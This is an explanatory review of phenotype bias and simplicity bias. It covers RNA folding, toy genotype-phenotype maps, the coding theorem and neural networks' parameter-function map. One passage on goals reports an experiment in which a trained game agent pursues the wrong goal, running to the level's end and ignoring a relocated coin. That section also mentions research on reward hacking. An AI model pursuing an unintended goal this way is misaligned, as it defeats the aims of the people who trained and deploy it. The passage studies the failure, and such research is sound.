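# Bias toward simple outputs in genotype-phenotype maps and in neural networks

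## What does it mean for a map from genes or weights to be biased?

A genotype-phenotype map is the rule that turns a genetic sequence into a trait. The best-studied case is RNA folding, where the sequence is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit and the trait is the shape the chain folds into. In maps like this, many sequences can produce the same trait, but a few traits come from enormous numbers of sequences while most come from hardly any. This unevenness is called phenotype bias. In many maps the common traits are also the simple ones, a narrower pattern called simplicity bias.

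The unevenness matters for evolution because mutations change sequences, and natural selection can act only on the traits those changes produce. Artificial neural networks have a similar map, from the numbers stored in the network to the function it computes, and training searches among those numbers. Much of the work on both subjects comes from the Oxford physicist Ard Louis and co-workers, who extended the idea from RNA to machine learning.

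### The terms from genetics

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen was the first to distinguish explicitly between an organism's genes and its physical characteristics, according to the review *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* (Nichol, Robertson-Tessi and colleagues, 2019). In the models that follow, a genotype is a string of letters from a fixed alphabet. RNA has four letters, so there are 4ᴸ RNA genotypes of length L. The phenotype is the trait the modeller chooses to track. A mutation is a change to the genotype during copying. The simplest kind, a point mutation, replaces one letter with another.

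Fitness measures how well a phenotype survives and reproduces in a given environment. A variant reaches fixation when its descendants make up the whole population. Chance plays a large part in fixation. In a population of N individuals, a single new mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has a 1/N probability of reaching fixation.

The neutral set of a phenotype is the set of all genotypes that produce it. *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) defines the frequency of a phenotype as the size of its neutral set divided by the total number of genotypes. This frequency is a property of the map and does not depend on how many organisms have the phenotype. The mutational robustness of a phenotype is the probability that a random point mutation leaves it unchanged, averaged over its neutral set.

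These definitions simplify by assuming that each genotype gives exactly one phenotype. Environment and chance also shape traits, and even a single RNA sequence switches between several folds. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* (Martin, 2026) instead gives each genotype a probability for each phenotype, and a phenotype's frequency becomes its average probability over all genotypes. Most papers use the simpler version, assigning each RNA sequence its lowest-energy fold.

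### A map small enough to count by hand

Greenbury and Ahnert (2015), in *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts*, defined a map without using chemistry. The genotype is a string of 0s and 1s. The phenotype is the part of the string from the left end through the first "11", which serves as a stop signal. The remaining digits have no effect. Strings without a stop signal all count as one "undefined" phenotype, much like RNA that does not fold. They used strings of 16 digits, but four are enough to illustrate the map.

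| Output | Inputs that give it | Frequency | Mean robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| undefined | 0000, 0001, 0010, 0100, 0101, 1000, 1001, 1010 | 8/16 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 1100, 1101, 1110, 1111 | 4/16 | 0.5 |
| 011 | 0110, 0111 | 2/16 | 0.25 |
| 0011 | 0011 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 1011 | 1011 | 1/16 | 0 |

The robustness column comes from flipping each digit in turn. In 1100, flipping the third or fourth digit leaves the output at 11, while flipping the first or second removes the stop signal, so two of the four possible mutations are neutral. In 0011, no mutation is neutral because flipping any digit changes the output.

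One way to pick a "typical" output of this map is to draw one of the five outputs at random, which gives each a 20% chance. Another is to draw one of the 16 inputs at random and see what it produces, which gives the undefined output half the time and 1011 one time in 16. The average size of a neutral set also depends on the method. It is 3.2 inputs when one draws outputs and about 5.4 when one draws inputs, because drawing inputs weights each output by the size of its neutral set.

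Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015), in *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map*, call the two procedures P-sampling (over phenotypes) and G-sampling (over genotypes). Mutation changes genotypes, so G-sampling is the more sensible first guess at what new variation will look like. In real maps, the two procedures give very different results. There are about 10¹² RNA sequences of length 20, and they fold into 11,218 different shapes, leaving aside the strands that do not fold. The most common 5% of the shapes account for 58% of the sequences, and the number of sequences per shape (the size of its neutral set) varies by more than a factor of ten billion.

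### What many genotype-phenotype maps have in common

RNA is not a special case. Greenbury, Johnston and colleagues (2014), in *A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure*, found the same skew in a model where square tiles stick together into larger shapes, a stand-in for proteins that assemble into complexes. A recent review, Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, lists properties that turn up in map after map:

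- Redundancy: there are far more genotypes than phenotypes.
- Skewed frequencies: a few phenotypes have very large neutral sets and most have small ones.
- High robustness, which grows roughly with the logarithm of frequency.
- Robust phenotypes tend to have more kinds of other phenotype within one mutation of their neutral set.
- Most phenotypes lie only a few mutations away from any given genotype.
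- An exponential bias toward simple phenotypes.

The third item is less obvious than the first two, but it can be derived in the toy map. If an output has a defining part l digits long, the other L − l digits are free, so its frequency is 2⁻ˡ and its robustness is 1 − l/L. Robustness therefore equals 1 + log₂(frequency)/L, and each halving of the frequency lowers robustness by 1/L, which is a quarter in the four-digit case. (The undefined output has no defining part, so the formula doesn't apply to it.) If the 16 inputs were assigned to outputs at random, an output with four inputs would have an expected robustness of only 0.2, because just three of the other 15 inputs would share its output. In the actual map its robustness is 0.5, because inputs that give the same output sit next to one another.

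Greenbury and Ahnert think this division into constrained and free positions is the general cause. RNA has a similar division, since mutations in the unpaired loops of a fold usually do less damage than mutations in the paired stems. The multi-author review *From genotypes to organisms* (2020) adds that a second likely cause is that letters far away in the sequence can affect whether a position is constrained. A toy model that reproduces the shared properties shows that a simple mechanism is enough to produce them, but it can't show that the same mechanism produces them in every real map.

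There are also exceptions. In Martin's comparison, frequencies varied much less in a simple model of protein folding than in RNA. In one version of the tile model, 203 of 277 phenotypes had no measurable robustness, although the other 74 accounted for 94% of the total frequency.

### Common outputs and simple outputs

Phenotype bias concerns only how many inputs produce each output. If we swapped the labels in the toy map, so that the eight strings without a stop signal gave "1011" and the string 1011 gave "undefined", the frequencies would be just as skewed. To claim simplicity bias, we must also measure the complexity of each output separately and check that the frequent outputs score low.

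The usual measure of an output's complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, use monkeys at typewriters to explain why simple outputs are more likely. A monkey typing at random on M keys has a probability of 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ of producing the thousand digits 010101…, the same as for any other thousand digits. If a computer runs what the monkey types as code, the monkey only has to type a 21-character instruction to print "01" 500 times, and the probability rises to 1/M²¹. The probability of a patternless string does not rise in this way, because no program much shorter than the string itself will print it.

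The length of the shortest program that produces an output is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and no general method can compute it. Researchers estimate it by writing the output as a string of bits and measuring how much a standard compression algorithm, similar to the one used for zip files, can shrink it. This estimate is called descriptional complexity. It can be badly wrong in particular cases. For example, a short program can generate the digits of π, but a compression algorithm shrinks them no more than it would random digits.

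With such a measure K(x) in hand, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, state simplicity bias as a ceiling on the probability P(x) that a random input gives the output x:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K(x) − b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on the output. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the ceiling. The formula is related to, but weaker than, the coding theorem from computer science.

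The inequality gives only an upper bound on an output's probability, so a simple output may still be rare. It also applies to individual outputs, not groups of them. The number of possible outputs roughly doubles with each additional bit of complexity, so complex outputs as a group can be as common as simple ones, or more common, even when each complex output is very unlikely.

The same paper contains a map with strong phenotype bias and no simplicity bias. The map multiplies a 32-bit input by a 32-by-32 table of numbers, each set at random to −1 or +1, and turns each of the 32 results into a 0 if it is negative and a 1 otherwise. More than half of the inputs produce fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, which is about as uneven as RNA of length 55. Yet an output's frequency is unrelated to its complexity, because which outputs are common depends on the table's random entries, and these take a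 long description. Dingle and colleagues then built tables in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place, so the first row determines the whole table. Simplicity bias appeared only when the first row was very simple. A map can evidently be biased for reasons unrelated to simplicity, so an uneven distribution of outputs is not enough to show simplicity bias.

### The terms for neural networks

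A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Once these are set, the network turns every input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. The complete pairing of inputs with outputs is the function that the network computes. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) named the rule from weights to functions the "parameter-function map".

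Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly shifting each weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent, uses a small random batch of examples at each step.

A single artificial neuron is enough to show the bias. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds a third number, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. If each weight and the third number can be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings, which compute 13 different functions. Twelve settings compute "always 0" and four compute "always 1". The other 11 functions have one setting each.

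Real weights vary continuously, so nobody can count their settings in this way. Instead of a share of settings, we use the probability that randomly drawn weights produce a given function, which depends on the distribution they are drawn from. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a network computes each function before it is trained on any data the prior over functions.

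| Genetics | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| genotype | one setting of the weights |
| phenotype | the function the network computes |
| genotype-phenotype map | parameter-function map |
| neutral set | all weight settings that compute the same function |
| frequency of a phenotype | probability of a function under random weights |
| point mutation | small change to the weights |
| fitness (higher is better) | loss (lower is better) |
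| random sampling of genotypes | drawing weights at random, without training |
| fixation | no close counterpart; the nearest is the function at the end of training |

The columns correspond only loosely in some places. Mutations arise regardless of whether they help, whereas a gradient step is computed to reduce the loss. Evolution also acts on a population, while ordinary training updates a single setting of the weights. Experiments therefore have to test whether results about the left column also hold for the right.

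### From functions to goals

A strong bias over the whole map can vanish once training examples rule out the most frequent outputs. Suppose first that the neuron above must output 0 for both (0, 0) and (0, 1). Fifteen weight settings do this, and the bias remains, because 12 of them compute "always 0" while the other three each compute a different function. If the neuron must instead output 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), "always 0" is ruled out and the bias vanishes, because each of the four functions that fit has exactly one setting.

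Mingard and colleagues trained networks with seven binary inputs on 64 of the 128 possible input patterns, which leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training examples perfectly. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would do no better than chance on the other 64 patterns. Trained networks often do much better, at least when the target is simple. According to the volume hypothesis, this is because solutions that work on new inputs fill more of weight space than solutions that do not. The evidence for this is mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes one set of experiments in which randomly drawn weights that fit the data generalised poorly, and another that supported the hypothesis.

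The same kind of choice arises when a network learns to act in a way that amounts to pursuing a goal. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2022), described in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When the coin appeared in random places instead, the agent kept running to the end, as skilfully as before. Such a failure is called goal misgeneralization. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had fitted the training levels equally well, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. That paper proves that training under such ambiguity may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations, but it does not show which of the fitting goals is likely. Phenotype bias suggests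 that training may reach the fitting goals that many weight settings produce.

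## Why do random inputs tend to give simple outputs?

A monkey typing code is far more likely to print "01" 500 times than a monkey typing the digits directly, because it has to hit only 21 correct keys instead of 1,000. That comparison counts only one program, but many longer programs print the same digits, such as the same instruction followed by useless lines, and each one adds to the probability. Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that, at least on an idealised computer, a patternless string cannot have so many long programs that it comes up as often as a regular one.

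### The coding theorem

The idealised computer is a universal Turing machine, which has unlimited memory and can run any program that any other computer can. Suppose it receives coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, until the flips form a complete program. No complete program may be the beginning of a longer one, so it is always clear where a program ends. The probability of getting a particular program of l bits is then 2⁻ˡ.

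Let K(x) be the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of its shortest program in bits, and P(x) the probability that coin flips print x by any program at all. Levin's coding theorem relates the two:

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

Here c is a constant that does not depend on x. The lower bound holds because the shortest program alone comes up with probability 2^(−K(x)), and the other programs can only add to that. Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, summarises the key idea in the proof of the upper bound. If k programs of n bits all print x, then some program of about n − log₂ k bits also prints it, give or take a constant. For example, if 1,024 programs of 100 bits print x, so does one of about 90 bits. Since 1,024 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁰, that program is about as likely as the 1,024 put together, so a string can't be common through long programs alone.

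K(x) depends slightly on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most the length of a translator between the two languages, which is the same for every x.

### A weaker version for ordinary maps

RNA folding is not a universal computer, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Dingle and colleagues derived a weaker version that does. The idea is that a frequent output has a short description simply because it is frequent. "The most common shape of RNA of length 55" picks out exactly one shape, however intricate that shape may look. In more detail:

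1. Write a program that goes through every input, applies the map f, and lists each output x with its probability P(x). The list may be enormous, but the program is short as long as f and the input size n come for free.
2. Give each output a code word, with shorter words for more probable outputs. Shannon–Fano–Elias coding lays the outputs along a line from 0 to 1, where each takes up a stretch of length P(x). The code word is the midpoint of the stretch, written in binary with just enough digits to identify the stretch. This takes about 1 − log₂ P(x) bits.
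3. The program and the code word together describe x. The shortest description of x for someone who already has the map, written K(x|f,n), is therefore at most −log₂ P(x) plus a constant. Rearranging gives P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x|f,n) + c).
4. Drop the map. Someone who does not have it needs at most K(f) + K(n) extra bits to describe it. If that is small compared with K(x), then K(x|f,n) is close to K(x).
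5. Replace K(x) with a computable estimate K̃(x), and let two constants a and b absorb the unknown terms.

The result is the simplicity-bias ceiling given earlier:

P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

The four-digit map with the stop signal "11" illustrates the coding step. Its "undefined" output has frequency 8/16 and takes up the stretch from 0 to ½. The midpoint is ¼, or 0.01 in binary, so the code word is 01. The output 1011 has frequency 1/16. If it takes up the last sixteenth of the line, its code word is 11111.

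The first three steps hold for any map that a computer can calculate. The fourth needs a simple map, and the fifth is an assumption that only tests can justify. Dingle and colleagues list five conditions:

- The map is simple, meaning that its description is short compared with those of its outputs. RNA folding qualifies because the folding rules stay the same however long the sequence is.
- There are far more inputs than outputs.
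- There are many outputs, because in a very small system the constants can hide the effect.
- The map is nonlinear, because a linear transformation of the inputs cannot favour any output.
- Few of the outputs are pseudorandom strings like the digits of π, whose complexity compression overestimates.

The slope a can be predicted without measuring any frequencies. If there are N_O outputs, their average probability is 1/N_O, and the ceiling should fall to roughly that level for the most complex output. Setting b to 0, its default value, and solving for a gives

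a ≈ log₂(N_O) / max K̃(x)

A fairly small sample of inputs is usually enough to improve on the default for b.

### Measuring complexity with a compression algorithm

Most of these studies estimate complexity with a method that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces. Each piece is the longest stretch that already occurs earlier in the string, plus one new symbol. A copied stretch may overlap with itself, so a repeating pattern takes only one piece however long it runs. The complexity is the number of pieces multiplied by log₂ of the string's length.

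Take two strings of 16 digits, for which log₂ 16 = 4:

- 0101010101010101 splits into 0 | 1 | 01010101010101. That is three pieces, so the complexity is 12.
- 0010111011010001 splits into 0 | 01 | 011 | 10110 | 100 | 01. That is six pieces, so the complexity is 24.

Dingle and colleagues average the counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, which makes no difference for these two strings. They also set the complexity of a string of identical digits to log₂ of its length. The second string scores 24 although it can be written out in 16 bits, so the units are not true bits for short strings. This is one reason the constant a need not equal 1.

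Dingle and colleagues first convert each RNA shape into a binary string. The standard notation for a shape uses a dot for each unpaired nucleotide and two matching brackets for each base pair. They replace each dot with 00, each left bracket with 10 and each right bracket with 01.

### Tests on RNA and other maps

RNA of length 55 has about 10³³ sequences and 10¹³ shapes. Dingle and colleagues folded 20,000 random sequences. There were too many possible shapes to measure frequency by counting repeats, so they used a separate sampling method to estimate the frequency of each shape they found. They calculated a = 0.32 from the formula and obtained b = 3.2 from the sample. The resulting line closely followed the upper edge of the data.

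With a = 0.32, each additional unit of complexity lowers the highest possible frequency of a shape by a factor of about 1.25, so 31 additional units lower it by a factor of about a thousand. A shape of this length is encoded as a string of 110 bits, and each Lempel-Ziv piece of the string adds about 6.8 units of complexity. Four or five additional pieces therefore make the highest possible frequency about a thousand times smaller.

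The same paper tested three maps unrelated to molecular shapes. The first is a set of equations for a circadian clock, with 15 adjustable parameters. Its output records whether the concentration of the final product is rising or falling at each of 50 moments. The second is a trading model in which a price moves at random but drifts back to an average. Its output records whether the price is above or below that average at each of 40 steps. The third uses L-systems, which are short rules for drawing branching plants.

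| Map | Random input | Share of outputs that takes half of all inputs | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNA, length 55 | sequence | under 0.1% | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| Circadian clock | 15 parameters | 2% | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Trading model | random price movements | 0.6% | 0.60 | −4.38 |
| Plant-growth rules | rules of up to 9 symbols | 3% | 0.13 | 2.41 |

In all four, the ceiling fell roughly exponentially with complexity, and the formula for *a* worked well. More recently, *How symmetry and complexity shape three-dimensional programmable self-assembly* (Agrawal, Bohlin and Louis, 2026) simulated cubes that stick together according to randomly chosen binding rules. It measured a structure's complexity by the least information needed to specify rules for building it, instead of using compression. The probability of a structure again fell approximately exponentially with its complexity.

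### When the map itself is complicated

The random table of −1s and +1s, whose common outputs are no simpler than its rare ones, does not meet the first condition. Its outputs have 32 bits, but describing the table takes 1,024 bits, one for each entry. The fourth step of the derivation fails because "the most common output of this table" is a short description only for someone who already has the table.

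The tables with shifted rows, known as circulant matrices, let researchers vary the complexity of the map gradually. Dingle and colleagues generated 25,000 of them, each 20 by 20. For each table, they divided the average complexity of all its different outputs by the average complexity of the outputs that random inputs produced. A ratio well above 1 means that the frequent outputs are simpler than the rest. Only tables with very simple first rows gave such ratios. This fits the derivation, because a patternless row of 20 digits takes about as many bits to describe as a patternless output of 20 digits. A map defined by such a row is therefore not simple compared with its outputs. How simple a map must be in general remained open.

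### Simple outputs that are rare

The coding theorem gives both a lower and an upper bound on an output's probability, while the bound for ordinary maps is only an upper one. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, found simple outputs with probabilities far below the upper bound in essentially every map they studied. The coding theorem's lower bound holds because a universal computer can always run the shortest program for a string. RNA folding can't run arbitrary programs, so a shape with a short description may still be hard to produce.

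Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, give a pair of RNA shapes of length 15 as an example:

- ((.(.(...).).))
- .((.((...)).)).

The two structures are both symmetric and have the same estimated complexity, yet the second is about 560 times more frequent. The first has several bonds with no neighbouring bond to stabilise them, which makes it physically hard to form. A similar case occurs in a finite-state transducer, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and has a fixed number of internal states. The output "15 zeros, then 15 ones" is easy to describe, but producing it requires counting to 15. A machine with five states has too little memory for that, so the string is rare.

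To measure how much such cases weaken predictions, Alaskandarani and Dingle drew pairs of outputs and guessed that the simpler one was more probable. Guessing blindly would be right half the time. When they drew the pairs by feeding in random inputs, the rule was right 78% to 82% of the time across four maps. When they instead drew pairs evenly from the list of outputs, its accuracy on the transducer dropped from 79% to 63%, so the rule works better for the outputs that random inputs often produce.

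The 2020 paper also offers a partial explanation of the exceptions, based on the complexity of the inputs. Anyone can describe an input p by giving the output x that it produces and then its position in the list of all inputs that produce x. With binary inputs of n digits, that list has 2ⁿ·P(x) entries, so the position takes at most n + log₂ P(x) bits. If the map is simple, this gives

K(p) ≤ K(x) + n + log₂ P(x) + c

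which rearranges to a floor on the probability:

P(x) ≥ 2^(−K(x) − [n − K(p)] − c)

The term in square brackets measures how much simpler p is than a patternless input. If any input that produces x is patternless, the term is close to zero and x must lie near the ceiling. An output can therefore be both simple and rare only if all its inputs are unusually simple. In the RNA pair, the most complex input scored 8.6 for the rare shape and 21.4 for the common shape.

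Unusually simple inputs are scarce, which limits how often random sampling produces these exceptions. Outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling have a combined probability of at most about 2^(−Δ+1), ignoring the unknown constant. For outputs at least 10 bits below, that is at most about one random input in 500. Dingle and colleagues found roughly this pattern in eight maps. The floor is harder to use because finding the most complex input for each output generally means checking every input, which they could do only for small maps.

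### Unknown constants and imperfect compression

The constants in the derivation become negligible for very long outputs, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they are small enough to ignore for strings of 50 or 110 bits. The bias is much less clear for RNA of only around 10 units. Dingle and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds well outside the range where they can prove it, and their evidence is that it fits the maps they tested.

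Estimating complexity by compression is another weak point. In *Beyond Typical Strings*, Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues (2026) compared five measures on strings of 200 bits. Nearly all random strings are complex, so they sampled every level of complexity equally to include enough simple ones. The 1976 Lempel-Ziv measure agreed closely with context tree weighting, a method that predicts each bit from the bits before it. It agreed less well with a measure that looks up short blocks in a table of complexities calculated from small Turing machines. Many strings were simple by the Lempel-Ziv measure but complex by the table.

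The measures also differed in stability. Flipping one bit of a simple string changed the 1976 Lempel-Ziv score by 7.8 on average and the score from a related 1978 method by 36. For random strings, the average change was 3.0 with both methods. The choice of measure therefore matters most for simple strings, which the bound predicts will be frequent.

But errors of this kind cannot explain the simple but rare outputs. Alaskandarani and Dingle point out that a compression algorithm that misses a pattern makes a simple output look complex. If that output is common, it will appear above the ceiling rather than far below it.

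### Why outputs differ in frequency at all

The bound limits how common a complex output can be, but it does not require any output to be common. A map that copies its input to its output is simple and satisfies the bound, yet all its outputs are equally likely, so a simple map is not necessarily biased.

The logistic map, a formula from chaos theory, repeatedly replaces a number x with μx(1 − x). Recording a 1 whenever the result is at least 0.5 and a 0 otherwise produces a binary string. When μ is close to 4, these strings show no simplicity bias. In *Simplicity Bias, Algorithmic Probability, and the Random Logistic Map*, Hamzi and Dingle (2024) added random noise at lower values of μ. They reasoned that with very little noise the strings would hardly vary, and with a lot of noise almost all strings would be equally likely. Simplicity bias appeared at some intermediate settings, but the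 ceiling on probability fell with complexity at a slope of only 0.27 to 0.37, while the theory predicts about 1. Hamzi and Dingle count any general inverse relation between probability and complexity as simplicity bias, so a map can show simplicity bias in their sense without matching the predicted slope.

In the 2020 experiments, some randomly built five-state transducers showed no bias, but all the biased ones favoured simple outputs. The coding argument explains why bias in simple maps favours simple outputs, but it doesn't explain why some outputs have more inputs than others.

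Greenbury and Ahnert offer one answer by dividing a sequence into constrained and unconstrained positions. In their stop-signal map, each additional digit in the defining part halves an output's frequency, while the number of outputs grows by a factor of about 1.6. Excluding the undefined output, the hundredth most common output has 11 defining digits and is 512 times rarer than the most common.

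The defining part works much like a code word, and Alaskandarani and Dingle compare the arrangement to Shannon–Fano coding. But its length depends on the map, and may not match how easy the output is to describe. With 16 binary digits, the output "fourteen 0s, then 11" is easy to describe, yet it fixes every digit and so has a frequency of one in 65,536. Free positions explain why frequencies differ, but the frequent outputs will also be simple in a general sense only if outputs with short descriptions need few fixed positions. This is often true of symmetric structures. Johnston and colleagues suggest this is because repeated parts can share the same instructions, which leaves more of the sequence free.

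Phenotype bias can also have sources other than constrained positions. Martin built a synthetic map in which genotypes are strings of 15 letters, each +1 or −1, and every phenotype has its own list of 15 random numbers. A phenotype's score is the sum of the letters multiplied by the corresponding numbers in its list. The phenotype with the highest score is the most likely result, and in the deterministic version of the map it is always the result. Phenotypes with larger numbers in their lists tend to occur more often, and frequencies vary over several orders of magnitude. When Martin rescaled all the lists to the same overall size, most of the bias disappeared. The bias was also weak when a phenotype's probability rose roughly linearly with its score instead of exponentially.

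In this map, whether a mutation at a given position changes the phenotype depends on the rest of the sequence, so no position is constrained in every sequence or free in every sequence. The model covers only phenotype bias, because its phenotypes are labels with random numbers attached and nothing in the model makes the frequent ones simple.

### A layered map with an exact solution

Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* solves a case in which both the unevenness and a kind of simplicity follow from the structure of the map. Suppose your mood, happy or sad, depends on the moods of Alice and Bob through one of 16 possible rules, chosen at random. Alice's and Bob's moods each depend on Carol's and Dan's, also through randomly chosen rules. The three rules can be chosen in 16³ = 4,096 ways, but there are only 16 ways your mood can depend on Carol's and Dan's.

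If all 16 rules were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 6%. Instead, "always happy" and "always sad" each have a probability of 17%. Each rule that makes you happy in exactly one or three of the four cases has a probability of about 5%, and each rule that makes you happy in two has a probability of about 4%.

Random inputs tend to give simple outputs because differences between cases can disappear but never come back. Each of the four combinations of Carol's and Dan's moods leads to a random combination of Alice's and Bob's. Your four final moods are therefore four random draws, with replacement, from the four entries in your original rule. If only one of those entries was "happy", the chance of drawing "sad" every time is (3/4)⁴, or about 32%. After that, adding more layers of friends cannot bring "happy" back. The arithmetic is the same as for a neutral mutation that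 drifts to loss or fixation in a population of four.

With k people in each layer, a rule has 2ᵏ entries. After very many layers, only "always happy" and "always sad" remain, each with probability one half. Well before that, at depths of up to roughly 2ᵏ layers, every number of happy entries becomes about equally likely among the other rules. Only a handful of rules have very few happy entries, but a huge number have about half, so each rule with about half gets a tiny share of the probability. Fink measures the information in a rule as the number of bits needed to state how many happy entries it has and then to pick it out from all the rules with that many. On this measure, each additional bit halves the probability, so the slope is 1. Low-information rules still do not dominate as a group, because the number of rules grows as fast as their individual probabilities fall.

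This result is exact, but its measure of simplicity is narrow, because a rule's probability depends only on how many happy entries it has. "Copy Carol" is as likely as "be happy if Carol's and Dan's moods differ". With eight people in a layer, "copy the first person" has 128 happy entries out of 256, so it is no more likely than a patternless rule with the same number. The calculation also assumes that each node is equally likely to compute any rule. An artificial neuron can compute only some rules, so Fink's exact probabilities do not apply to neural networks.

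## Do natural RNA molecules take the shapes that random sequences take?

Random RNA sequences fold into a small fraction of the possible shapes, and most of those shapes are simple. In living cells, RNA molecules of up to a few hundred nucleotides mostly have similar shapes, despite their long history of selection. By folding random sequences on a computer, researchers can predict which shapes occur in nature and roughly how often.

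These comparisons concern non-coding RNA, which acts directly in the cell instead of carrying instructions for a protein. An RNA strand folds because its bases pair with one another. The pattern of pairs is called its secondary structure. The dots and brackets used earlier, called dot-bracket notation, represent this structure. A run of neighbouring pairs forms a stem. The secondary structure largely determines the three-dimensional shape, which is much harder to predict.

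### Drawing sequences or drawing structures

In *The structure of the genotype-phenotype map strongly constrains the evolution*, Dingle, Schaper and Louis (2015) took natural sequences of 20 to 126 nucleotides from fRNAdb, a database of functional RNA. They folded each one with the Vienna package, a standard folding program, and compared the resulting structures with those of randomly drawn sequences (G-sampling) and with structures drawn at random from the list of possible ones (P-sampling).

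Natural RNA molecules closely resemble folded random sequences. At length 55, a random sequence folds into a structure with just under four stems on average, while a structure drawn from the list of possible structures has nine or ten. Natural molecules cluster around the lower number. Their mutational robustness and neutral set sizes also match those of random sequences. Most sequences of this length fold into only 0.1% or so of the structures, and roughly 75% of natural molecules fold into these same structures.

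This evidence is indirect because it compares the properties of structures, not how often each structure occurs. Structures that differ by a single base pair count as different, so the same one rarely appears twice in a database, which makes its frequency in nature impossible to measure.

### Grouping structures into abstract shapes

To get around this, researchers group similar structures into "abstract shapes", which have five levels of increasing coarseness. In this notation, [] is a stem that ends in a loop, and an underscore is any other unpaired stretch, whatever its length. Here is one structure of 25 bases at three of the levels:

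| Level | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-bracket | every base | `..((..((...))..)).((...))` |
| 1 | stems, interruptions in stems and unpaired stretches | `_ [ _ [] _ ] _ []` |
| 3 | stems and interruptions in stems | `[ [] ] []` |
| 5 | how stems sit beside or inside one another | `[] []` |

Levels 2 and 4 fall in between. Level 5 omits both the interruption in the first stem and the lengths of the stems.

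In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) used these shapes to count frequencies directly. They folded five million random sequences at lengths 40 and 55, and one million at each of four longer lengths. After removing duplicates, they then folded every natural non-coding sequence of the same lengths in RNAcentral, a large public database.

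| Length | Level | Natural sequences | Natural shapes | Of these, found by random sampling | Possible shapes, roughly | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3 | 3,160 | 18 | 18 | 10⁴ | 0.92 |
| 55 | 3 | 8,619 | 63 | 63 | 10⁷ | 0.93 |
| 70 | 5 | 78,075 | 16 | 16 | 10⁶ | 0.94 |
| 85 | 5 | 76,143 | 25 | 24 | 10⁸ | 0.86 |
| 100 | 5 | 20,314 | 35 | 35 | 10⁹ | 0.95 |
| 126 | 5 | 14,318 | 68 | 68 | 10¹² | 0.92 |

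Random sampling found 224 of the 225 natural shapes. Between 10³ and 10⁶ random sequences, depending on the length, were enough to find essentially all of them, although there are about 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible sequences of length 126. *Is evolution predictable?* (Dingle, 2023) reports that all 68 natural shapes at that length are among the 98 that random sequences produce most often.

The last column gives the correlation between the logarithm of a shape's frequency in the database and the logarithm of its frequency among random sequences. A value of 1 would mean that all the shapes lie on a straight line. Because the frequencies span four or five orders of magnitude, a shape can be several times more common in nature than predicted and still lie close to the line. Some of the correlations are also based on few shapes, such as the one for length 70, which uses 16.

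The number of possible shapes is less certain than the number of natural ones. It comes from a formula that counts permissible patterns of stems, and there may be no sequence that folds into some of those patterns. A shape's absence from the RNAcentral database is also weak evidence that selection acted against it. At length 55, random sampling produced 183 shapes, of which 63 occur in RNAcentral. But the random sample was nearly 600 times larger than the natural one, so it would contain more of the rare shapes even if selection favored none of them over the others.

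### Whether the natural shapes are simple

If natural frequencies follow random ones, natural RNA should also be biased toward simple shapes. Johnston and colleagues tested this with fRNAdb, measuring complexity by Lempel-Ziv compression. At length 30, they could use full dot-bracket structures. The database contained 17,603 of about three million possible structures, and more compressible structures were much more likely to appear in it. At length 100, they used 16 level-5 shapes. At both lengths, frequency fell steeply as complexity increased, in both natural and random RNA.

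They also found that structure frequencies in natural and random RNA had a correlation of 0.71 at length 30 and 0.92 at length 100. The lower correlation may be partly due to noise, because the 40,554 natural sequences of length 30 averaged just over two per structure, too few to measure most frequencies well.

### Do the databases represent nature?

All these comparisons assume that a shape's share of a database resembles its share in nature. Dingle and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable because databases grow mostly by collecting sequences that are conserved across genomes. They add that a strong human bias would be unlikely to match the frequencies found in random sequences by accident.

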